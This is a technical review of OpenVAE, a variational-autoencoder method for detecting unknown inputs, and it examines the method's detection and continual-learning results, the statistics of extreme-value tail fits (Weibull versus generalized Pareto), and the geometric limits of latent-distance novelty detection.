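Reconstruction error detected more of the photographs than OpenVAE did, but it missed almost all the handwritten digits. OpenVAE had no comparable failure. This matters because users must choose a criterion before they know what unknown inputs will arrive.

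The same failure occurred after training on AudioMNIST, where reconstruction error detected 0.614% of MNIST and OpenVAE detected 99.91%. Detection was much easier for models trained on MNIST. All the criteria detected at least 90% of every unknown dataset, and reconstruction error did slightly better than OpenVAE on five of the six. In the preprint, Mundt and colleagues conclude that testing only models trained on MNIST is generally insufficient.

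The journal article labels the results of the separate classifier's latent fit "OpenMax", but the preprint labels the same numbers "latent EVT" (extreme value theory). The numbers probably come from a Weibull fit to that classifier's own codes, without the adjustment of class scores that defines OpenMax. If so, the comparison tests the effect of joint training and provides little evidence about OpenMax as Bendale and Boult designed it.

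Detection also differed substantially between training setups. After training on clothing images, the separate classifier's latent fit detected 96.22% of MNIST and 73.85% of SVHN. The variational classifier, its closest equivalent in the workshop study, detected 67.42% and 32.06%. The setups differ in several ways, including the noise added to the training images in the later study, and neither study isolates the cause of the difference.

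### Stability across training runs

Both studies report a single detection rate for each combination of model and dataset, without reporting how much it varies between training runs. With 10,000 test images, a rate of 96% has a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points. Retraining the same network from different random starting weights could change the rate much more.

Mundt and colleagues also trained a second set of models with dropout, which is the closest thing to a repeated run. OpenVAE's detection rates changed by less than one percentage point on every unknown dataset, for all three training datasets. After training on clothing, the rates ranged from 94.56% to 96.81%.

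The other criteria were less stable. Detection with the latent fit on the separate clothing classifier fell from 93.00% to 55.48% on AudioMNIST and from 73.85% to 44.54% on SVHN. Entropy outperformed it on AudioMNIST and KMNIST. Detection with the separate autoencoder's reconstruction error rose from 31.33% to 99.83% on KMNIST. Because dropout and retraining changed together, these differences do not show the effect of either one alone. They make OpenVAE's consistency more convincing, although two runs are very few.

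### The effect of filtering on continual learning

The same boundary can filter the generated images that a model rehearses when it learns new classes. Mundt and colleagues tested this by introducing a dataset's ten classes two at a time and measuring the final accuracy on all ten. They repeated each experiment five times. The preprint reports results for the wide residual network and for a small network with two hidden layers of 400 units.

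| Dataset and network | One model, no filter | One model, filter | Separate models, no filter | All real data kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, residual | 64.34% | 93.24% | 96.64% | 99.29% |
| MNIST, small | 60.88% | 87.31% | 89.74% | 98.84% |
| FashionMNIST, residual | 58.82% | 69.88% | 63.21% | 89.24% |
| FashionMNIST, small | 62.72% | 66.14% | 68.49% | 87.35% |
| AudioMNIST, residual | 81.49% | 87.72% | 47.42% | 97.87% |
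| AudioMNIST, small | 69.76% | 81.84% | 48.42% | 96.43% |

The filter improved the single model in all six cases by raising accuracy on old classes. With the residual network on MNIST, accuracy on the first two digits rose from 19.86% to 92.35%, while accuracy on the two newest stayed at about 99%. The gain on FashionMNIST was much smaller, and even with the filter, accuracy was still about 20 percentage points below that of a model with access to all the real data.

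A separate generator and classifier, without any filter, worked better than the filtered single model in three of the six cases, including both on MNIST. The journal article does not show this. Its results table lists 75.47% on MNIST for deep generative replay, the method that inspired the separate models, but that figure comes from other researchers. The version tested in the preprint reached 96.64%.

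The filter also raised final accuracy when the model learned whole datasets in sequence, from 81.10% to 91.13% when clothing came first, followed by written and then spoken digits, and from 89.46% to 94.06% in the reverse order. With a decoder that generates images pixel by pixel, the filter raised accuracy on FashionMNIST from 63.05% to 80.85% and on AudioMNIST from 63.44% to 90.23%.

A final experiment used larger photographs (256 by 256 pixels) of five types of flower, with fewer than 100 images per type. Mundt and colleagues added one type at a time and found that the filter improved all three generative models they tried. The best model was trained by introspection, in which the encoder learns to tell real images from generated ones and the decoder learns to fool it. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained on all the real images. The pixel-by-pixel model ran only once because a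 single experiment took three weeks.

Mundt and colleagues tested rehearsal and detection separately. These experiments measure the quality of rehearsal, while the detection rates come from models that had learned one dataset of real images. Neither set of results measures detection during continual learning, so detection could be better or worse after several rounds of rehearsal.

### What kinds of novelty the tests cover

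Unlike the C2AE tests, the detection experiments never split a single dataset into known and unknown classes. For example, no model was trained on nine types of garment and then tested on the tenth, which would have the same size, background and photographic style as the known ones.

The clothing and handwriting datasets are greyscale, while CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and SVHN contain colour photographs, so a detector could separate the two groups without recognising any object. MNIST and KMNIST both contain small greyscale images of handwriting but have different classes, and OpenVAE trained on MNIST detected 99.73% of KMNIST. That result is stronger evidence that the method detects new classes than the similar rate for photographs, although Japanese characters still differ from digits in their strokes.

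The journal article reports no detection results for a model trained on photographs. In the workshop study, the joint model trained on SVHN detected 95.14% of CIFAR10 and 93.49% of CIFAR100. All three datasets contain small colour photographs, but animals and vehicles look very different from close-up house numbers. Mundt and colleagues used much larger photographs of flowers to test rehearsal, but did not report detection results for them.

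The numerical comparisons also cover only one operating point, a false-rejection rate of about 5%. Mundt and colleagues plot rejection rates over a range of cut-offs but do not report AUROC or detection rates at a much lower false-rejection rate, such as 0.1%.

The preprint also includes a plot of a clothing model with only two latent dimensions. Most of the unknown inputs, which were spoken digits from AudioMNIST and photographs from CIFAR10, fell into a single cluster in the middle, away from the clusters of the known classes. Mundt and colleagues point out that the model would have to divide this cluster before it could learn the new classes. The same may not happen with 60 latent dimensions.

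### Concrete defects and later applications

*Designing Deep Neural Networks for Continual Learning in an Open World* (Mundt, 2021) applied the method to photographs of damaged concrete bridges. The model had to recognise five kinds of defect: cracks, spalling (where the surface has broken away), mineral deposits, exposed steel bars and corrosion stains. Several can occur in the same image, so the classes overlap more than garments or digits do. The average codes for exposed bars, spalling and corrosion were similar in most latent dimensions.

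Mundt tested detection by measuring the Euclidean distance of bridge images and ImageNet photographs from the average code of each class. The ImageNet photographs were much farther away. He calls this example "somewhat contrived", since a bridge inspection system is unlikely to encounter ImageNet's many dog breeds.

He also selected three bridge images to illustrate more realistic uses. The model accepted every part of an ordinary image of a crack. In the second image, it flagged a dark, blurred corner where the classifier had wrongly predicted mineral deposits, but it missed false predictions of exposed bars and spalling elsewhere. The third image was badly overexposed, and the model flagged all of it, including parts where the classifier had found the crack correctly. A high outlier probability can warn that an image is unusual, but a classifier can also make mistakes on images that resemble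 its training data. Without detection or false-rejection rates, these examples do not measure the method's performance.

Later research extended the approach to other kinds of data. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) treats each known state of an industrial process as a class and each rejected input as an unknown fault. Its fitting procedure is nearly the same as OpenVAE's. The survey *The Rendezvous Between Extreme Value Theory and Next-generation Networks* reports that Yu and colleagues had already used Weibull fits for fault diagnosis, but on the scores of a convolutional network. It also describes a detector of unknown identities that fits a reversed Weibull distribution to the distances within each class.

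*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) applies extreme value theory to a classifier's latent space to reject both out-of-distribution inputs and adversarial ones, which are altered slightly to mislead the classifier. It assumes that known classes form compact, well-separated clusters, usually measured with Euclidean distance. Success with such a classifier would not confirm OpenVAE's detection rates, because a different encoder can place the same unknown input much closer to a known class.

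## Is the tail fit statistically justified?

A Weibull curve that fits the known distances badly can still give a cut-off that separates clothing from digits, because many different cut-offs would do so. High detection rates therefore do not show that the fit is good. The fit matters when a user relies on the curve for the false-rejection rate, especially a rate so low that almost no measured distances lie beyond the cut-off.

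### The limit law for the largest distances

OpenVAE fits a Weibull curve to the 300 largest distances in a class of 6,000. These are excesses over a threshold, so their limit law is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), not a Weibull. Vignotto and Engelke raised this objection against the Extreme Value Machine, and it also applies to OpenMax and OpenVAE.

The GPD and Weibull curves differ at the threshold u. The density of the excesses there is f(u)/(1 − F(u)), which is finite and positive for any smooth distribution with data around u. A GPD can match this value because its density at the threshold is 1/σ. A Weibull curve that starts at the threshold cannot match it unless κ = 1, because its density there is zero if κ is above one and infinite if κ is below one. The two families share only the exponential distribution, where κ = 1 and ξ = 0.

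The difference may still be small in practice. Belzile and Davison fitted a GPD to ten million normal values above the 95% point and obtained ξ = −0.117, although the limit is zero. If the excesses follow a GPD with ξ = −0.12 and a scale of one, the best-fitting Weibull curve by maximum likelihood has κ ≈ 1.07 and λ ≈ 0.92.

| Tail distances farther out | Excess under the GPD | Excess under the Weibull |
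|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 3.54 | 3.80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.70 | 5.55 |

The Weibull works well as a flexible curve for the nearer 90% of the tail. With a 5% tail, that covers false-rejection rates down to 0.5%, which a user can check against measured distances. Farther out, the Weibull cut-off is too high. One tail distance in 1,000 should exceed the cut-off of 5.55, but only about one in 9,000 would, so the detector would accept more unknown inputs than necessary.

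A sample of 300 excesses has about three values beyond the 1-in-100 point, so it could hardly reveal the error. The limit theorems support extrapolating the GPD beyond the data, at least approximately, but not a Weibull used only as a flexible curve. The GPD also has no more parameters than a Weibull with a fixed shift.

### Translation and flipping in libMR

libMR is a software library for Weibull fits, and the pseudocode for OpenMax calls its FitHigh function. According to PyPI, the index of Python packages, the library's classes "track translation and flipping" of the data. Translation adds a constant to every value, and flipping reverses the sign. PyPI's *LibMR, the MetaRecognition library* adds that the fitted object keeps these transforms to compute later scores. The scale and shape alone therefore do not determine the outlier probability ω. A new distance has to go through the same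 transforms first.

A Weibull fitted directly to the distances has no upper endpoint. If the software first negates the distances and adds a constant to make them positive, the fit on the original scale is a reversed Weibull, which has a finite upper endpoint.

The size of the translation matters as well, because a Weibull with two parameters always starts at zero. If the translation moves the threshold to zero, the fit is the one in the table above. If it moves the threshold to a large positive number c, the best κ grows in proportion to c, and (1 + y/c)^κ approaches e^(y/s), where y is the excess and s = c/κ. The fitted curve then approaches

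ω = 1 − exp{−e^((y − m)/s)}

This is the Gumbel distribution for minima, whose upper tail falls much faster than an exponential one. For exponential excesses with a mean of one, maximum likelihood gives s ≈ 1.62 and m ≈ 1.56. The outlier probability at the threshold is then 0.32 instead of zero, and it stays positive below the threshold. A cut-off meant to reject one tail distance in 1,000 falls at 4.7 instead of 6.9, so it rejects about nine in 1,000. Two programs that each fit "a Weibull to the largest distances" can therefore reject very different numbers of known inputs.

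### How many distances belong in the tail

Raising the threshold reduces the bias caused by including ordinary distances, which need not follow the limit law, but it leaves fewer distances to fit, so the estimates vary more from sample to sample.

OpenVAE's 5% tail contains 300 distances in a class of 6,000 but only 10 in a class of 200. Belzile and Davison suggest a minimum of about 20, however large the sample, and a 5% tail contains that many only in classes of at least 400. The 20 distances per class that worked best for OpenMax just meet this minimum. The flower experiment had fewer than 100 images per type, so a 5% tail would contain fewer than five distances.

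The number of excesses strongly affects the accuracy of an extrapolated cut-off. With a true ξ of −0.12, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.05 for 300 excesses and 0.28 for 10. If a user extrapolates from a 5% tail to a false-rejection rate of 0.1%, the correct cut-off lies 3.1 scale units above the threshold. With the scale held fixed, an error of one standard error in ξ moves the cut-off to 2.9 or 3.4 units for 300 excesses, and to 2.0 or 5.4 for 10. Errors in the estimated scale usually offset part of this, but the large-sample formula for the standard error is unreliable for 10 values.

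A fixed percentage also conflicts with the theory. The estimates converge on the true values only if the number of excesses grows with the sample size while the fraction of the sample they make up shrinks towards zero. A constant 5% leaves some bias even in the largest class.

For smooth distributions, that bias can be very small. Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to a million excesses from several known distributions and estimated the 99.9% point, which corresponds to a false-rejection rate of 0.1%. For a gamma distribution, the estimate was within 0.5% of the truth even with a threshold as low as the 80% point. For a lognormal distribution, which converges more slowly, the estimate was 2.8% too high with a threshold at the 80% point and 0.1% too high with a threshold at the 95% point.

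They also simulated samples of 2,000 and used the true answer to find the threshold that gave the best estimate. It was usually between the 87th and 90th percentiles, which leaves 200 to 260 excesses, whereas a 5% tail would leave 100. A 5% tail may well be too small for this purpose in classes of a few thousand or fewer, provided that the distances have a smooth distribution.

### Choosing and checking a threshold

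Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and found none that was best in every case. The simplest is to look for the threshold above which the mean excess plot is straight. For ξ = −0.12, the line should fall by about 0.11 for each unit of distance. The last few points are calculated from very few distances and can vary widely, so the plot needs uncertainty bands.

A parameter stability plot shows the estimate of ξ over a range of thresholds. The estimate should level off where the GPD begins to hold. But neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so a smooth curve is weak evidence that it does. The plot also doesn't show whether the GPD fits the data at any threshold.

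A quantile plot shows how well the GPD fits the excesses. It plots the j-th smallest of the k excesses against the fitted GPD's quantile at probability j/(k + 1). If the model fits, the points lie near the diagonal. Simulating samples from the fitted GPD and refitting the curve to each shows how far the points could stray by chance. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2025), whose method the review describes, automate this comparison by choosing the threshold with the smallest average gap between observed and fitted quantiles over many resampled datasets.

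A goodness-of-fit test summarizes the gap between the observed and fitted distributions in one number. The Anderson–Darling statistic, for example, gives extra weight to the tails. Because the parameters are estimated from the same excesses, the p-value has to come from simulations that repeat the fit. A test on 10 excesses has little power to detect a bad fit. Testing 20 thresholds in each of 10 classes at the 5% level would produce ten rejections on average even if the model were correct in every case. Tests at different thresholds reuse the same data, so multiple-testing corrections that assume independence lose their guarantees.

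Different thresholds can still lead to similar results. Belzile and Davison applied many of the threshold selection methods to 3,311 summer rainfall totals from Padova. Methods based on the GPD gave thresholds from 13.6 mm, with 663 excesses, to 53.1 mm, with 34. The estimates of ξ ranged from 0.07 to 0.24, but the estimated rainfall level for a 100-year period ranged only from 108 to 125 mm. A second group of methods, most of which use Hill's estimator, gave estimates of that level from 48 to 348 mm. Hill's estimator assumes a positive ξ, which cosine distance cannot have.

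The corresponding check for latent distances is whether the cut-off stays about the same over a reasonable range of tail sizes. Belzile and Davison doubt that a correct threshold exists, since most distributions change gradually from their centre to their tail.

Another option is to model the departure from the limit law directly, using second-order theory. Steyn, de Wet and colleagues propose this for distances learned by an image network in *Open-Set Recognition with Second-Order Extreme Value Theory*. They claim good results on image benchmarks, but their conference abstract gives no figures. Belzile and Davison found second-order quantities extremely difficult to estimate, and methods that fix them in advance tended to be more stable. An improvement would therefore be most plausible for classes with very many examples.

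### Do training distances represent new inputs?

The theorems apply to independent distances from one distribution. Training distances violate this condition, first because the class mean is computed from the same codes. Each code pulls the mean slightly towards itself, so its distance is a little too small. With unit normal codes, new inputs have distances larger than training distances by a factor of about 1 + 1/n, where n is the size of the class. This matters only for small classes. In 60 dimensions, a cut-off that rejects 5% of the training distances would reject 5.02% of new inputs for n = 6,000 and about 5.7% for n = 200.

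Overfitting of the encoder is a more serious problem. High-dimensional distances concentrate in a thin shell, so even a small difference between training and new distances matters. If new distances were 5% larger than training distances, a cut-off set for a 5% false-rejection rate would reject 14% of new inputs, and one set for 0.1% would reject 0.7%. More training images would not correct the curve unless they also reduced the overfitting.

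OpenVAE's restriction to correctly classified inputs also removes large distances from the tail, so the curve can understate the false-rejection rate for the whole class. Suppose the classifier gets 120 of the 6,000 training images in a class wrong, and all 120 are among the 300 images with the largest distances. Once they are removed, the cutoff for the top 5% of the remaining 5,880 images is a distance that 6.9% of the original class exceeds. If the 120 images had the largest distances in the class, 2% of the class would lie beyond every distance used in the fit.

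Classes can also be mixtures, such as boots and trainers within one class of shoes. A random sample from a mixture still satisfies the assumption of one common distribution, but a less compact subtype makes up a growing share of the larger distances. For example, suppose distances are exponential, with a mean of one for 90% of a class and two for the other 10%. The smaller group then makes up 37% of the largest 5% of distances and 92% of the largest 0.1%. A curve fitted to the 5% tail therefore reflects both groups, while the extreme cut-off depends almost entirely on the smaller one. The mean excess plot would rise before levelling off. The cut-off would also be wrong if the subtype were more common in use than in training.

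Held-out inputs solve the first two problems. Once training has fixed the encoder and the class mean, the distances of randomly drawn held-out inputs are independent and come from one distribution. If the user keeps the misclassified inputs, the sample also represents the whole class. Held-out inputs don't fix the poor fit of a simple curve to a mixture, but they can reveal it.

Holding out 5% of a class of 6,000 leaves 300 inputs, so the largest 5% of their distances number only 15. That is too few for a separate fit but enough for a rough check of the curve fitted to the training data. If the curve fits well, about 15 of the 300 inputs should lie beyond the fitted threshold, though the count would usually vary between 8 and 23 by chance. A count of 40 would show that the boundary is too tight. The outlier probabilities of the inputs beyond the threshold should also be spread evenly between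 0 and 1.

### Measured tails of learned representations

In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) fitted a GPD to cosine similarities from a contrastive encoder, which learns to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image and different codes to different images. Using only similarities above a high threshold between different images, they obtained ξ = −0.39. This GPD followed the data closely on a quantile plot, but an exponential tail did not. The exponential tail also gave some probability to similarities above 1, the maximum possible value.

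A high cosine similarity is a small cosine distance, so this measurement describes the smallest distances between pairs of images, whereas the boundary of a class depends on the largest distances to its mean. If directions were spread smoothly near each image, the geometry of cosine distance would give ξ = −2/(d − 1), and −0.39 would correspond to about six dimensions. That would suggest codes occupy far fewer dimensions locally than the encoder provides. But the estimate pools many images and uses a finite threshold, which can also make ξ more negative. Erol and colleagues warn against applying the pooled result to every image. Their study supports fitting a GPD with a free shape parameter to cosine scores from a trained network, but the value −0.39 does not apply to distances from a class mean.

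*PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025) tests extreme value fits more thoroughly. It looks for generated samples that lie suspiciously close to a training example, which may mean that the generative model has leaked private data. It fits Weibull and Gumbel distributions to the smallest nearest-neighbour distances within the training set and keeps whichever fits better. The data were three image collections, two tables of personal and banking data, and a set of human genomes.

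They checked the fit graphically, plotting the fitted probability of each distance against the observed share of smaller distances for both the training data and held-out examples. A band around the diagonal showed how far the held-out shares could vary by chance. Within the fitted range, the points followed the diagonal on all six datasets. Below that range, where the curve extrapolates, some datasets departed from the diagonal, most clearly the genomes and the face photographs in CelebA. Repeating the fit on ten random splits of the data gave similar curves, with the same two datasets varying most.

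Szatkownik and colleagues conclude that the extreme value assumption holds generally, but the evidence is weaker where the fit is extrapolated. They chose the fitted range by inspecting each dataset. The upper end of that range varied from the 1st percentile of distances for CelebA to the 20th for the genomes, so the results don't support using a single tail size for all data.

The ordinary Weibull is a limit law for minima, such as nearest-neighbour distances, so good fits to those distances do not justify using it for the largest distances to a class mean, which are maxima. In a mixture of subtypes, the two kinds of extreme also come from different parts of the data. Very small nearest-neighbour distances come mainly from the densest regions, whereas very large distances to a mean come from the most scattered subtype.

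The close agreement between training and held-out distances does not settle the question of overfitting either. The genome distances were counts of differing positions and involved no encoder. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the codes came from DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had trained separately. OpenVAE's encoder learns from the same inputs whose distances determine the boundary, so the same plot could look quite different for OpenVAE. Running the test on it would require only held-out inputs and their distances to the class means.

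## When does a large latent distance mean that an input is new?

A fitted tail can show that a latent distance is rare among known inputs, but rarity alone does not prove that the input is unknown.

### Rarity and novelty

Extreme value theory extrapolates within a single distribution. Engelke and colleagues explicitly treat points far from the training data as draws from the training distribution that have low probability but are "bound to happen in the long run". If one known input in 100,000 exceeds some distance, a system that processes a million known inputs should receive about ten such inputs, which are rare but not new.

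*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes outlier detection from out-of-distribution detection. An outlier may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, so finding one does not mean the distribution has changed.

Bayes' rule shows what a tail fit leaves out. Let p(d) be the density of latent distances for known inputs, q(d) the density for unknown inputs, and π the share of inputs that are unknown. Then

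P(unknown | d) = πq(d) / [πq(d) + (1 − π)p(d)]

The fit estimates p(d) for large distances but not q(d) or π. If q equals p, the probability that an input is new is π at every distance.

Suppose the codes of one known class follow a normal distribution in 60 dimensions with variance one in each. A Euclidean cut-off of 8.89 then rejects 5% of known inputs, but the share of unknown inputs it rejects could be almost anything:

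| Codes of the unknown class | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Same spread, centre 10 units from the known mean | Over 99.9% |
| Same spread, centre 2 units from the known mean | About 10% |
| Same centre, half the spread | Almost none |

The tail fit is identical in all three cases. In the last one, the detector rejects known inputs more often than unknown ones.

A distance above a true upper endpoint would be stronger evidence that an input is new, because the known distribution could not produce it. But a fit can produce an endpoint where none exists, as it does for normally distributed codes. Unknown inputs can also have distances below a true endpoint. Vignotto and Engelke acknowledge the same limitation in the first check of their GPD classifier, which tests whether an input lies outside the region that known data can occupy. If an unknown class overlaps that region, the check can miss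 its members.

An extreme distance does not identify its cause, either. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) use the outlier probability ω to choose which images a person should label next. They suggest picking images with ω between about 0.5 and 0.95 and avoiding those near one, which may be noise or corrupted data. An image from a new class could also have ω near one, and this rule would exclude it too.

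### A class with two clusters

OpenVAE represents each class by one mean, which works best if the codes of that class form one compact cluster. The training objective does not require this. The codes only have to lie on the correct side of the linear classifier's boundaries.

Suppose a class of shoes contains equal numbers of boots, with codes around (−3, 0), and trainers, with codes around (3, 0). Both clusters have a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate. The class mean is (0, 0), six standard deviations from the centre of either cluster. An unknown input encoded at the mean has a distance of zero and an outlier probability of zero, so it scores as more typical than any boot or trainer. The Euclidean cut-off that accepts 95% of the class is about 3.9, and roughly four-fifths of the accepted area lies outside the circles that hold 95% of each cluster.

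A linear classifier cannot correct the error, because it gives each class a convex region. If it labels both clusters as shoes, it also labels every point on a straight line between them as a shoe. The unknown input is therefore accepted and confidently mislabelled as a shoe.

Cosine distance has the same weakness. If the two clusters lie in directions 90 degrees apart, their mean direction is halfway between them. Typical known codes have a cosine distance of about 0.29 from the mean, while a code halfway between the clusters has a distance of zero. If the clusters lie in opposite directions, their mean is close to the origin and its direction depends on sampling noise. Using several means per class would fix these examples, but this requires choosing the number of means.

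### Unequal spread and irrelevant dimensions

Euclidean distance weights all directions equally. Suppose the codes of a class have a standard deviation of 5 along one axis and 1 along the other, so that the 95% cut-off is about 9.9. An unknown code 6 units from the mean along the short axis is six standard deviations away, but the detector accepts it because its distance is below the cut-off. About a quarter of known codes are farther from the mean than that. The detector rejects a known code 11 units away along the long axis, although it is only 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

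The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the covariance matrix Σ of the known codes:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

In the example, it equals 6 for the unknown code and 2.2 for the known one. However, Σ describes only how known codes vary, which may have little to do with how unknown codes differ from them.

Suppose unknown codes match the known ones in 59 dimensions and differ by four standard deviations in the remaining one. At a false-rejection rate of 5%, a detector that used only that dimension would catch about 98% of the unknown codes. The Mahalanobis distance over all 60 would catch about 40%, because ordinary variation in the other 59 hides the difference.

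Li and colleagues found this effect in four image classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful combinations of features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, they had to use the unknown data to find those combinations, and the combinations did not transfer to other unknown data. In one network, the 32 combinations that helped detect ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from unknown classes, made the detector worse at recognising photographs of textures and wildlife as unknown. A tail fit cannot choose the combinations because it is applied after the distances have been computed.

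### The centre of a class

Even when a class's codes are exactly normally distributed, a one-sided distance test handles the region near the class mean badly. A code exactly at the mean has a Euclidean distance of zero, so the test gives it the lowest possible outlier probability. But in 60 dimensions, known codes with unit variances typically lie about 7.7 units from the mean. The nearest of 6,000 would usually be about 5.3 units away, and only about two codes in 10¹⁵ would fall within 3 units.

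The density of the normal distribution is nevertheless highest at its centre, so a density score would also rate the central code as typical.

An input encoded near the mean code of a class need not resemble any known input. A linear encoder maps the average of all training images in a class to the mean code. The average of 6,000 shoe images is a blur, and a deep encoder may also place it near the mean code. A detector could reject unusually small distances as well as large ones, but the fit to the largest distances does not help set a lower cut-off.

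Cosine distance has a similar blind spot along the line from the origin through the class mean. Any code on that line has a distance of zero, whatever its length. A typical known code has a cosine distance of about 0.46 if the mean has length 5 and the codes have unit variance in all 60 dimensions.

The length of a latent code can matter for detecting novelty, and cosine distance ignores it. Mundt and colleagues describe the unknown inputs clustered in the middle of their two-dimensional clothing plot as separable by their distance to the known classes. This holds for Euclidean distance. But if ten class means were spaced evenly around the origin of such a plot, every code would point within 18 degrees of one of them, so its cosine distance to the nearest mean could not exceed 0.05. In 60 dimensions, a code can point further away from every class mean, so the plot doesn't show how well cosine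 distance works there.

### Different inputs with the same code

Better geometry cannot help if the encoder maps unknown inputs onto known codes, a failure called feature collapse. Any rule that rejects the codes in some region satisfies

detection rate − false-rejection rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

Here P and Q are the distributions of known and unknown codes, and TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same region. If P and Q are identical, TV is zero and no detector using these codes can beat guessing. Encoding can reduce the TV between two sets of inputs but never increase it.

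In the opening clothing experiment, OpenVAE's detection rate for digits exceeded its false-rejection rate by 91 percentage points. By the same inequality, the total variation distance between the codes of digits and garments must be at least 0.91, apart from sampling error. This rules out severe collapse for this pair of datasets, but not for another unknown class.

Li and colleagues produced a clear case of collapse by training a classifier on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR10 and testing it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog, because a few features were enough to tell cats from vehicles.

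Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the detection error comes from overlapping features. For each ImageNet classifier, they trained a linear "oracle" on features from both known and unknown images, although a real detector would have no unknown images to train on. Even the oracle could not clearly separate known from unknown images on the harder datasets, and they call its remaining error irreducible. That claim is too strong, because a curved boundary might do better than a flat one. For example, if unknown features filled the gap between two known clusters, a linear oracle would fail, but the distance to the nearest cluster would easily separate known from unknown.

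Mundt and colleagues give a similar example. A network that learns to tell cars from airplanes might rely on the blue sky behind the airplanes, and would then classify a ship on a blue sea as an airplane. They also concede that nobody knows in advance whether an encoder's output for an unseen kind of input will be meaningful. This applies to variational encoders as much as to ordinary classifiers.

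### What a decoder preserves

A decoder should reduce feature collapse because the code must then include details that do not help distinguish the known classes, such as the shading of a shoe. An unknown object that differs in any of these details is more likely to receive an unusual code.

Mundt and colleagues hypothesize that this explains OpenVAE's high detection rates. Their workshop comparison supports the hypothesis for models trained on clothing but not for those trained on digits. Neither study measured which features the codes retained.

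The argument also has a gap, because reconstruction only requires the code to describe features that vary among known inputs. FashionMNIST contains only grey images, so a decoder can learn to output grey without information about colour from the code. Training therefore does not determine how the encoder responds to a red object. It may produce an unusual code or ignore the colour, depending on how the network extrapolates.

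A more powerful decoder can also rely less on the latent code. Mundt and colleagues explain that their pixel-by-pixel decoder can model local details from the previous pixels, so the latent vector holds only global information. A new class that differs from the known ones only in fine texture could then be harder to detect from its code.

### How β affects detection

The weight β on the Kullback–Leibler penalty determines how much information the codes retain. A model with a single input feature and no classifier shows how. Suppose the feature has variance v, the encoder and decoder are linear, and the decoder's output has a fixed variance s². Solving for the best encoder and decoder gives two cases:

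- If v > βs², the code carries information about the feature. A share 1 − βs²/v of the code's variance comes from the input, and the rest is noise.
- If v ≤ βs², the code is pure noise and the decoder ignores it.

For v = 4 and s² = 1, the informative share is 97.5% at β = 0.1 and 75% at β = 1. It reaches zero at β = 4, where known and unknown inputs have the same distribution of codes.

As β increases, the model loses the features with the lowest variance first. A small logo changes few pixels, so its variance is low and the encoder may drop it while keeping the overall shape of a shirt. If an unknown class differed from shirts only in such details, latent distance could not reveal it. The classifier in OpenVAE preserves the features that separate the known classes, even at a high β, but an unknown class may differ from them in other features.

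If β is too small, the latent space can become a lookup table, in which similar images need not have nearby codes. A large distance is then weaker evidence that an image is unusual.

The strength of the penalty depends on both β and how the software scales the loss terms. Mundt and colleagues divide the penalty by the number of latent dimensions and the reconstruction loss by the image's width and height. For a 28 by 28 image and 60 latent dimensions, their β = 0.1 corresponds to 0.1 × 784/60, or about 1.3, in an objective that sums both terms without these divisions. The penalty is therefore slightly stronger relative to reconstruction than in a standard variational autoencoder, although β = 0.1 would make it ten times weaker if neither term were divided.

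Known data alone are not enough to choose the best β for detection. Reconstruction error and classification accuracy measure how well the codes describe known inputs, but the features that distinguish an unknown class may hardly vary in the training data.

### Radar images inside the known region

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether new data fall outside the known region of a latent space. They trained classifiers on 806 simulated radar images of ten types of target, adding heavy random noise during training. They then scaled all codes to length one and measured the distance from each test image's code to the nearest code in a reference set of noisy simulated images. The cut-off distance rejected 1% of the reference set.

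The table gives the range of results for four networks, which they selected from 50 to represent different levels of accuracy.

| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the training noise | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real radar, similar viewing angle | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real radar, steeper viewing angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |
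| Photographs of objects, or random noise | 100% | No known classes |

Between 68% and 84% of the real radar images from similar angles fell inside the known region, although none came from the simulated distribution. The detector flagged clean simulated images more often than these real images, yet the networks classified the clean images more accurately. More than half of the clean images were the original training images without the added noise, so a large latent distance did not mean that the underlying picture was new.

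Within a dataset, distance was still somewhat related to errors. On the real images from similar angles, accuracy was 10 to 24 percentage points lower for flagged images than for accepted ones. But the network that flagged the most images from the steeper angle also classified that set most accurately. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is a poor proxy for whether a network can do its task on new data.

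The study is only indirect evidence about OpenVAE. Its networks had no decoder, its detector used nearest neighbours instead of class means and a tail fit, and its real radar images showed known types of target, which an open-set recogniser should accept. Rainey and colleagues also chose the amount of training noise by checking accuracy on some of the real images, which may have made the encoder encode real and simulated images more similarly. The results show that a change of distribution can leave latent distances within the known range, but not how often new classes do so.

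### Can a detector learn from known data alone?

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that out-of-distribution detection is not learnable, in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, without assumptions that restrict the unknown distribution. A problem is PAC learnable if, in every case the assumptions allow, some algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best available error as the training set grows.

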